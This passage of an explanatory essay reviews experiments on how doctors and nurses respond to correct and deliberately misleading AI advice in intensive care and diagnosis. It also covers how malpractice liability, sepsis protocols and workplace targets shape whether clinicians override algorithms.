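For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the machine. The scripts covered the technology's benefits and limits and the legal position. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both juniors, had decided to stop a dangerous dose but then allowed it. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen. In a real unit, the pressure could be greater because the nurse would often be a colleague whose judgement the doctor has good reason to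 trust.

Several features of the simulation made bad advice easier to reject. The doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the system in live use. Being asked about stopping the machine encouraged them to look for danger. Festor and colleagues also chose unsafe doses that most intensivists would find inappropriate, and acknowledge that this may have raised the proportion that the doctors stopped.

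### Taking only part of the advice

The doctors at Imperial had to stop or accept each recommendation as a whole, but many clinicians accept only part of a recommendation when they are free to choose. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) tested a version of the AI Clinician with 24 intensive care clinicians: 15 senior doctors, three doctors in specialist training, and six advanced practice providers, a group that includes nurse practitioners. Each participant thought aloud while working through four cases based on real patients, three of them with the AI's advice. They chose whether to increase, reduce or maintain the fluid and the vasopressor.

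Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. The advice was unusual, but nobody could say whether it was wrong. Participants matched the AI on both treatments in 42 per cent of decisions when they saw its advice and 33 per cent when they did not.

Participants used the advice in four ways, which that small difference does not show. Seven ignored it in every case. Two accepted some part of it in every case, and three either followed it completely or made the decision themselves. The remaining twelve did what the team calls negotiating. One doctor, for example, planned to start with fluid and add the recommended vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond. Another accepted the vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well.

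About 30 of the 72 decisions made with advice fully matched the AI's recommendation. From the transcripts, the team judged that the AI had fully changed the participant's mind in only 12. Most of the other matches would have occurred anyway, much as doctors who had never seen the AI Clinician sometimes agreed with it.

Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these participants saw several reasonable options and had reasons for the parts they rejected. But the AI Clinician calculates a value for each pair of fluid and vasopressor doses. A doctor who gives the recommended vasopressor dose with a different amount of fluid may be giving a pair that the program ranked much lower. Evidence for the AI's policy would not show that this combination works, and its effect on patients is unknown, as Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge.

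Participants had specific reasons for doubting the AI. It sometimes recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines and became suspicious when it did not. Eleven wanted to examine the patient further, for instance by raising her legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Those who negotiated accepted surprising advice more readily for patients who seemed stable than for those who were deteriorating.

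Several participants who ignored the AI said that it had made them doubt a decision they would otherwise have made without much thought. Participants rated the advice as more useful when charts explained it, but the charts did not noticeably change their decisions. In the experiment with 86 doctors, Nagendran and colleagues had also found that those who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice. Asking clinicians whether an AI helps them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence on them.

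### Diagnoses and early warnings

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, so experimenters can measure the harm from bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. These clinicians read case descriptions of patients whose lungs had suddenly begun to fail, with test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

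The clinicians first judged two cases alone, then six with an AI's predictions. For three of the six, the team used a model deliberately trained to be biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one such model, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, a sign of age that has no bearing on pneumonia.

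| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73 per cent. The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven percentage points lost to the biased model, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Many clinicians may not have understood what the heatmaps meant. As Jabbour told Malcom and Smith, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

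The biased model seems to have lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, but accuracy also had more room to fall than to rise. At 73 per cent accuracy, bad advice can spoil 73 right answers in every 100, while good advice can correct only 27 wrong ones. Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or 15 per cent of the possible fall, and the standard model raised it by 2.9 points, or 11 per cent of the possible rise. With heatmaps, the shares were 12 and 16 per cent. This calculation is rough because the standard model also made mistakes and the biased one may sometimes have been right, but it suggests that clinicians were about as easy to mislead as to correct.

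The absolute numbers matter more to a hospital. If the model is biased for a fraction f of patients, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

2.9(1 − f) − 11.3f

which is positive only if f is below 2.9/14.2, or about 20 per cent. A model that fails for a quarter of a hospital's patients would therefore lower its clinicians' average accuracy, even if it helped with all the others.

Correct AI explanations may not help beginners. In *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, Solan (2026) reports a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve their accuracy. Beginners presumably have plenty of wrong answers to correct, so high starting accuracy is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

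Nursing students performed much better with good predictions, but bad predictions hurt their performance even more than good ones helped it. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe their experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The participants reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI, a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, annotations pointing out relevant data, or both.

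Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The algorithm made poor predictions for some patients whom nurses assessed easily on their own. When nurses saw these misleading predictions, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how participants thought about the patients, and do not attribute the mistakes to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

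Someone who does that with a patient like the woman with pneumonia might see a low predicted risk and never call the doctor. But nearly all the participants were students, so the results are weak evidence of how an experienced intensive care nurse would react.

### Doctors with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 44 doctors registered in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors were offered the chatbot's original recommendations, and the other half were offered a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors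 into three of the six recommendations.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group offered only correct advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group offered some wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Doctors offered some wrong advice put the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for the other group.

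These averages include the three cases without errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap may come from help the second group did not get, rather than from harm caused by the errors. The experiment cannot separate the two because no group worked without AI advice.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

Doctors who can't recognise bad advice when they first see it might learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 doctors recruited online, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each doctor saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately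 learned whether the patient had recovered.

The AI's labels were worthless. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates:

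effectiveness = P(recovery with the drug) − P(recovery without it)

This gives 70 − 20 = 50 in the first experiment and 70 − 70 = 0 in the second.

| True effectiveness | AI's label | Share of patients treated | Doctors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 |
| 50 | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 |
| 0 | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 |
| 0 | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 |

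In the first experiment, the doctors withheld an effective drug from many patients labeled "low sensitivity". If they had treated these patients as often as the others, about five more in every 30 would have recovered. In the second experiment, they gave a useless drug to more than half of all patients and rated it moderately effective.

For patients with the "high sensitivity" label, the average ratings were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage who recovered after treatment. Many doctors may have judged the drug by these recoveries alone, without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. The label made this mistake harder to discover. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients with this label and so saw only about three go without the drug.

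But a lack of evidence cannot fully explain the doctors' ratings of the drug. In the second experiment, the average doctor left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover. The doctors still gave the drug an average rating of 47 for these patients.

Vinas and colleagues interpret this more charitably. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification. This could justify their first few decisions, but it doesn't explain why their ratings remained so far from what they had seen. Their opinion of AI doesn't explain it either, because doctors in the first experiment who considered the system reliable did not follow its labels more than the others.

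The labels might have misled doctors just as much if they had come from a colleague. All patients in these experiments had an AI's label, so the experiments could not test this. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI.

An intensivist would find it even harder to learn from outcomes, because it becomes clear whether a patient in septic shock will survive only after days of treatment and dozens of decisions.

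### Why the results differ

What doctors do depends largely on how easily they can see the error. An intensivist can recognise a tenfold overdose at once, but a false diagnosis of pneumonia in a breathless 85-year-old is plausible. In the drug experiments, only a comparison of recovery rates could show that the labels were wrong. However, the nurses' results show that people can miss an AI's error even in cases they could easily judge without it. The nurses misjudged patients whom they would probably have assessed correctly if they had seen no prediction.

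The doctors at Imperial also had an advantage over the nurses because they had prescribed their own dose before they saw the AI's. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that people deferred more when they saw an AI's recommendation first, and that the effect was particularly strong among doctors who began with a chatbot's explanation.

Expertise helps doctors reject wrong advice, but mainly when it is expertise in the task itself. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 per cent correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice on a skin problem. They also cite a radiology study in which task experts rejected poor advice considerably more often than other doctors did, though the advice still influenced the experts. This could partly explain why intensivists choosing doses in sepsis resisted bad advice better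 than the hospital clinicians reading chest X-rays.

Further years of experience seem to matter much less among people who already specialise in a task. Nagendran and colleagues found no meaningful link between the 86 doctors' experience and how closely they followed the AI. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the only two participants who always accepted part of the advice were senior doctors. At Imperial, junior doctors stopped unsafe advice about as often as senior ones, but asked for a second opinion far more often (70 per cent of the time, compared with 28). *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports on 225 doctors working on cases in their own field, neurocritical care. They made harmful decisions far more often when an AI's advice was harmful than when it was sound, and experience gave no clear protection.

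Relying less on an algorithm does not necessarily mean using it well. Sivaraman and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed an AI's advice whether it was good or bad, while novices followed too much of the bad advice. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, these experienced clinicians would have a high RSR and a low RAIR. The Imperial doctors did better, because they stopped unsafe advice almost three times as often as safe advice.

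Written cases may exaggerate how easily doctors are misled. A doctor at a bedside can examine the patient, repeat a blood test or wait an hour to see whether the fluid works, and the clinicians who wanted an ultrasound would normally have been able to do one. These checks help only if doctors use them, and the doctors at Imperial, who had a mannequin and a full chart within reach, hardly returned to them after seeing dangerous advice. The simulation also left out the interruptions, other patients and tired staff of a real unit. No experiment has presented the same errors both on paper and at a bedside, so the size and even the direction of the difference are uncertain.

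It is unclear whether chatbots mislead doctors more than older systems because they give fluent reasons for their answers. A chatbot can explain a wrong diagnosis in the language of a competent colleague, while a wrong dose on a screen comes with little argument. The gap between good and bad advice was perhaps 28 points for ChatGPT and about 14 points for the X-ray models, which produced a gain of 2.9 points when they were sound and a loss of 11.3 when they were biased, compared with no advice. The larger gap for ChatGPT could come from fluency, from more convincing errors or from the scoring, since the two teams scored different things. Fluency is not necessary to mislead, because a bare percentage misled the nurses.

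Chatbots have improved since the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, so doctors now meet fewer errors of this kind. That would reduce the total harm but might also make each error harder to catch, because a doctor who has seen several hundred good recommendations in a row may check the next one less carefully. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test that. Each session took hours at most, and a third or more of the planted recommendations were wrong.

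## The cost of disagreeing with an algorithm

The doctors in those experiments could reject an algorithm's advice without facing any consequences. In a hospital, rejecting it often leaves a record, and the doctor may have to defend the decision to a manager or a court if the patient comes to harm. That could push doctors to follow advice they believe is wrong. Researchers have tested part of this explanation on members of the public acting as jurors. There is less evidence on protocols and targets, and clinicians often dismiss alerts, which seems to contradict the explanation.

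### How courts judge a doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice generally must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and injured them as a result. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe this framework as common to the US and Germany. The duty is seldom in dispute once a doctor has begun to treat someone. To decide whether the doctor breached it, a court compares the doctor's conduct with a standard of care. Courts traditionally based this standard on what doctors customarily do, but some now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done in the circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually decides after hearing rival experts. A German court appoints its own expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

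A doctor can therefore be wrong without being negligent. If the woman in septic shock dies after the specialist gives her more fluid, the specialist has a good defence, because many competent intensivists would have done the same. Her family would also have to prove causation, which in most US courts means showing that another treatment would more likely than not have saved her. That is hard because septic shock often kills patients despite good treatment.

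A recorded warning from an algorithm can help the family with both points. Suppose the sepsis alert on the first night had appeared at 22:10 and the doctor on duty had dismissed it at 22:11. The log would show that the doctor had a reason to examine her and may not have done so. An expert could also use the time of the alert to work out how much earlier she could have received antibiotics. Similar evidence exists in radiology, where some institutions keep permanent records of what an AI found on each image, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor who ignored the software would be departing from normal practice.

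Hindsight makes a record of an overridden alert more damaging. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it. An AI that flagged the abnormality had pointed it out before the harm occurred. Courts also see a skewed sample of overrides. If a doctor rightly dismisses fifty false alerts and wrongly dismisses one true one, only the patient whose alert was true has a reason to sue.

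### What mock jurors decided

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are few established precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Researchers have therefore used invented cases to study the question. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published two such experiments in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results. In one experiment, 652 people read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. In the other, 682 people read about a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The team randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty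 of care, with a "no" counting as siding with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
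| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its warnings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. When the AI had found the brain bleed, the share siding with the patient was 16.6 percentage points higher than with no AI (p = 0.01), and for the lung cancer it was 13.5 points higher. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was 6.3 points lower than with no AI for the brain bleed (p = 0.33) and 1.7 points lower for the cancer, so agreeing with the AI gave radiologists no clear protection. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

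Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, at least in the case of the brain bleed. When participants learned that half of the AI's warnings were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent, not significantly different from the result without AI. In the cancer case the same information lowered the share by only 5.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of about 136 people. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that people are more forgiving of human error when reminded that the AI is imperfect. The figure for all-clears may have worked differently, because participants could reasonably conclude that the bleed was hard to see if an AI whose all-clears are wrong only 1 per cent of the time had missed it too.

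The team's next study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, varied how many times the radiologist looked at the scan. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed, which the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked only after the AI's warning. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after it, and saw no bleed either time. When the radiologist looked once, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist looked twice. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* compares the 52.9 per cent with the 56.3 per cent from the earlier experiment without AI.

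The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so participants must have given the radiologist credit for taking more care. But the careful radiologist both looked twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. No one knows whether a second look would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026). Reading every scan twice also takes time that many departments don't have.

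### Blame for treatment decisions

An intensivist often has to choose between two defensible treatments, whereas a brain bleed is either there or not. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a case closer to that choice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited about 2,000 US adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual one of 4,500 mg. Her doctor either followed the recommendation or rejected it and gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made this decision, and a higher rating meant less liability.

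Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with US adults, German adults and German doctors, who stood in for the experts German courts appoint. The table lists the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI followed | Standard dose, AI rejected | Unusual dose, AI followed | Unusual dose, AI rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
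| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In 2020, Americans rated both the standard dose and the unusual dose 1.22 points lower when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. They rated the standard dose only 0.68 points higher than the unusual one. The AI's agreement therefore counted for nearly twice as much as medical custom, even though the unusual dose was five times the normal one.

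Tacconelli and colleagues present their US results as a replication, and the pattern is the same. But the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Perhaps Americans had become less impressed by AI in the three years between the surveys. German doctors penalised rejecting the AI's advice by 0.76 points when the dose was unusual and by 0.24 points when it was standard, though the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. German adults penalised the doctor by 0.30 points for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice, and by almost nothing for giving the unusual dose against it.

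Both teams conclude, reassuringly, that a doctor who receives unusual advice seems free to follow or reject it, because participants rated the two choices about equally. The ratings were similar because a doctor who rejects unusual advice loses the AI's support but gains that of customary practice. An intensivist might be less reassured, because the AI Clinician on average recommends less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give, so a doctor who overrode it would often be giving the customary treatment. The US results suggest that custom would protect that doctor less than it would protect a doctor whose software agreed with the treatment. However, neither study included a version without AI, so they cannot show whether having the software leaves a doctor who gives standard treatment worse off.

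All of these participants read a short text and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together. The ratings from Tobia and colleagues and from Tacconelli and colleagues also come from a single cancer case, and nearly all are above the middle of the scale, so participants tended to find even the rejections reasonable.

### When overriding is better for the patient but riskier for the doctor

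A simple calculation shows how far such attitudes could separate a doctor's interest from a patient's. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor believes there is a probability p that the algorithm is wrong. If a mistake in either direction does equal harm, the patient is better off with an override whenever p is above 1/2, as in the earlier calculation about stakes.

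Now let o be the chance that the doctor loses a lawsuit after a mistaken override, and f the chance of losing one after mistakenly following the algorithm. Overriding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the doctor's risk is (1 − p)o from overriding and pf from following. Overriding is safer for the doctor only if (1 − p)o is less than pf, which means

p > o / (o + f)

Nobody knows the real values of o and f, but Bernstein and colleagues' results can stand in for them. The share of participants who sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality can serve as o, and the share who did so when the AI had missed it too can serve as f. For the brain bleed, the threshold is 0.729/(0.729 + 0.500), or about 0.59. A doctor who believes the algorithm is wrong with a probability between 0.50 and 0.59 would therefore help the patient by overriding it, but the doctor would be safer following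 it.

In 100 such disagreements with p at 0.55, following the algorithm harms 55 patients and overriding it harms 45. If every harmed patient sued, doctors who followed the algorithm would lose 27.5 lawsuits (0.500 × 55), and doctors who overrode it would lose 32.8 (0.729 × 45). The doctors who overrode it would harm ten fewer patients but lose about five more lawsuits.

The same method gives a threshold for each of the team's other conditions.

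| Case | o | f | Doctor is safer overriding if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 0.729 | 0.500 | 0.59 |
| Lung cancer | 0.787 | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| Brain bleed, error rates disclosed | 0.488 | 0.340 | 0.59 |
| Lung cancer, error rates disclosed | 0.731 | 0.564 | 0.56 |
| Brain bleed, radiologist looked twice | 0.529 | 0.500 | 0.51 |

Disclosing error rates hardly changes the threshold, because it lowers o and f by similar proportions. Doctors become less likely to lose in court, but disagreeing with the algorithm becomes no safer relative to following it. Looking twice almost removes the gap, but only if f stays at 0.500, and nobody has tested whether it does.

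The figures are shares of individuals, which are an imperfect substitute for a jury's probability of reaching a verdict. Juries tend to adopt the view most of their members held at the start, so a difference between 73 and 50 per cent among individuals could become larger among juries. Also, when the AI missed the abnormality, the radiologist had agreed with it but had not necessarily followed it.

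The harms are often unequal too. If wrongly dismissing a sepsis alert is nine times as harmful as wrongly following it, the patient is better off with an override only when p is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The doctor's threshold is still o/(o + f), so the law distorts the decision only when the ratio of o to f differs from the ratio of the harms. The two ratios probably differ here, because few families sue over an unnecessary course of antibiotics. If o were 0.73 and f were 0.01, the doctor would be legally safer treating the patient unless p was above 0.986.

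This is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments to protect themselves. Bernstein told Bettelheim he fears it will lead to more scans and examinations. In the Penn State report, Baird says the consequences of disagreeing with an AI are so serious that radiologists have an incentive not to, and that patients face anxiety and further tests as a result.

But lawsuits are rare. Localio and colleagues estimated in 1991 that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. If 2 per cent of harmed patients sued, the threshold would stay the same, but the five extra lost lawsuits would fall to about one per thousand disagreements. Doctors may still fear lawsuits more than that number warrants. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52 per cent named the fear of a lawsuit as a source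 of stress.

Intensive care staff may worry less about responsibility. For *Building a house without foundations?*, McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) interviewed 59 of them in 24 countries. Most saw no significant problem with responsibility as long as AI was just another tool, because the clinician would then remain responsible. Few had used such a tool, though, and no one seems to have tested whether the risk of a lawsuit changes what intensivists do with an algorithm's advice.

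### Protocols, permission and targets

Clinicians deal with protocols on every shift, though most will never face a jury over an algorithm. In the US, much of the pressure around sepsis comes from SEP-1, a measure that the federal Medicare agency uses to assess hospitals. It requires up to six steps within strict time limits: a lactate test, blood cultures before antibiotics, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a set volume of fluid, vasopressors if shock persists, and a repeat lactate test. If staff miss any required step, the whole case counts as a failure. A hospital that completed each of the six steps 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass in 0.9⁶ = 53 per cent of cases. Nguyen and colleagues report an actual average of about 49 per cent. Since the 2026 fiscal year, the result has also affected part of what Medicare pays a hospital.

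Hospitals use alerts to start the SEP-1 steps on time, although SEP-1 doesn't require anyone to obey an algorithm. This seems to work. Nguyen and colleagues describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with specialised nurses and remote consultations, and compliance rose from 68.4 to 78.3 per cent. Once an alert starts the protocol, a doctor who dismisses it risks a failed case and questions about it, while giving unnecessary antibiotics does not count as a failure.

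The fluid requirement creates a similar imbalance. The woman with pneumonia received her 30 millilitres per kilogram, but a doctor might want to give less to a patient with a weak heart. The doctor can do so under the measure by recording the volume and the reason, but only the smaller dose requires this explanation. Even careful staff cannot always tell how a case will count. In one study of three hospitals, reviewers agreed on when a patient's sepsis had begun in only 36 per cent of cases.

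The pressure may still do more good than harm. Nguyen and colleagues cite a large study in which Medicare patients whose care complied with SEP-1 were less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients whose care did not. The debate continues because some failures to comply reflect complicated illness more than poor care. If the protocol is right for most patients, some pressure to follow an alert could also correct doctors who are too slow to suspect sepsis.

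Nurses often have less freedom to depart from a protocol than doctors do. In 2023, Lisa Bannon of *The Wall Street Journal* described a cancer nurse in California, Melissa Beebe, whose patient triggered a sepsis alert. Beebe was sure the patient did not have sepsis, because his leukaemia could explain the abnormal blood count. Hospital rules required her to follow the protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, as the protocol required. Beebe also represented a nurses' union at the hospital, so she was not a neutral witness.

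Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by another union, National Nurses United. Twenty-four per cent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Among those nurses, 17 per cent could override it themselves, 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 per cent could not override it. A union survey on a contested subject probably attracts nurses with complaints, so the respondents may not represent the profession. Requiring a doctor's approval to override an algorithm can also protect patients, especially when the nurse is inexperienced.

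Rank can discourage doctors from overruling an AI even when no written rule forbids it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior emergency doctor whose department's guideline tells her to consult an AI about chest pain. She believes that it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The AI gives a 76 per cent likelihood to a diagnosis that fits the patient's symptoms, but the treatment for it turns out to be dangerous. They suggest that overruling the AI may feel to her like overruling a senior colleague's advice over the phone.

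Small administrative tasks could have a similar effect because clinicians face them so often. Limongi (2026) argues in *Deciding with the machine* that when nurses must justify every disagreement with the software, they learn that it is easier to agree. He proposes letting them record disagreement with a single click. That would save time, but a written reason may be the best evidence a clinician has if the patient is later harmed. A clinician who wrote "leukaemia explains the white cell count" could show that she had considered the alert, as could the radiologist who looked twice.

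A clearer example of managerial pressure comes from outside intensive care. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Managers had reportedly told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length, and later within 1 per cent. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

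For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours, so such a target makes sense only as an average over many patients. An employee who allowed one patient two extra days would then have to cut two days from other patients' stays. The target also rewards employees for agreeing with the algorithm, whether or not its prediction is right. UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict helps to plan patients' care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

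Patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota the same month, alleging that the company used the predictions to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Why clinicians still dismiss most alerts

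Clinicians often dismiss alerts, which is surprising if disagreeing with an algorithm has serious consequences for them. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug safety warnings, which appear when a doctor orders a medicine that might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Limongi describes a nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alerts, dismisses the next one by reflex, which clinicians call alert fatigue.

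Many overrides of algorithmic alerts are correct. Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) examined 2,448 drug warnings that clinicians had overridden in intensive care and judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug was about six times as common after the inappropriate overrides as after the appropriate ones. Most drug warnings come from simple rules, but machine-learning alerts can be just as unreliable. A separate team (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at a Michigan hospital and found that it would have raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed two thirds of all patients with sepsis.

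These numbers help explain the dismissals. If 88 per cent of flagged patients do not have sepsis, a doctor who dismisses an alert has an 88 per cent chance of being right before examining the patient, and a reassuring examination could raise that above 95 per cent. Doctors may also have to respond to the alert dozens of times a week. Following it every time would take far more time than dismissing it, and the legal risk of each dismissal is tiny and distant by comparison.

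High override rates therefore show that pressure to agree is often too weak to overcome frequent false alarms and lack of time, not that it is absent. A doctor can close a pop-up in a second, but a nurse who wants to stop a sepsis protocol may have to find a doctor first. A dosing system that was usually right would raise few false alarms, so clinicians would have less experience of safely ignoring it and more reason to fear a jury if they did. Staff in the same unit can dismiss most drug warnings because of alert fatigue and still feel pressure to comply with sepsis alerts, most of which they follow.

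### Who else could be liable

Patients can also sue the hospital or the company that made the software. A claim against the company usually rests on product liability, which requires proof that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. The company can also argue that it gave the necessary warnings to the doctor, who was then responsible for the patient. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that causation is harder to prove when the AI is opaque, because it may be impossible to establish why it made an error.

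Contracts can protect the company further. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after heart screening. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Some contracts contain indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover the other's legal costs and damages. NSO, which provides malpractice insurance for nurses, advises buyers in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* to bargain for indemnification and against disclaimers.

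A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In the US, the researcher Martin Hilbert told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Public opinion may lag behind these legal changes, since a group at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than software vendors, hospitals or regulators.

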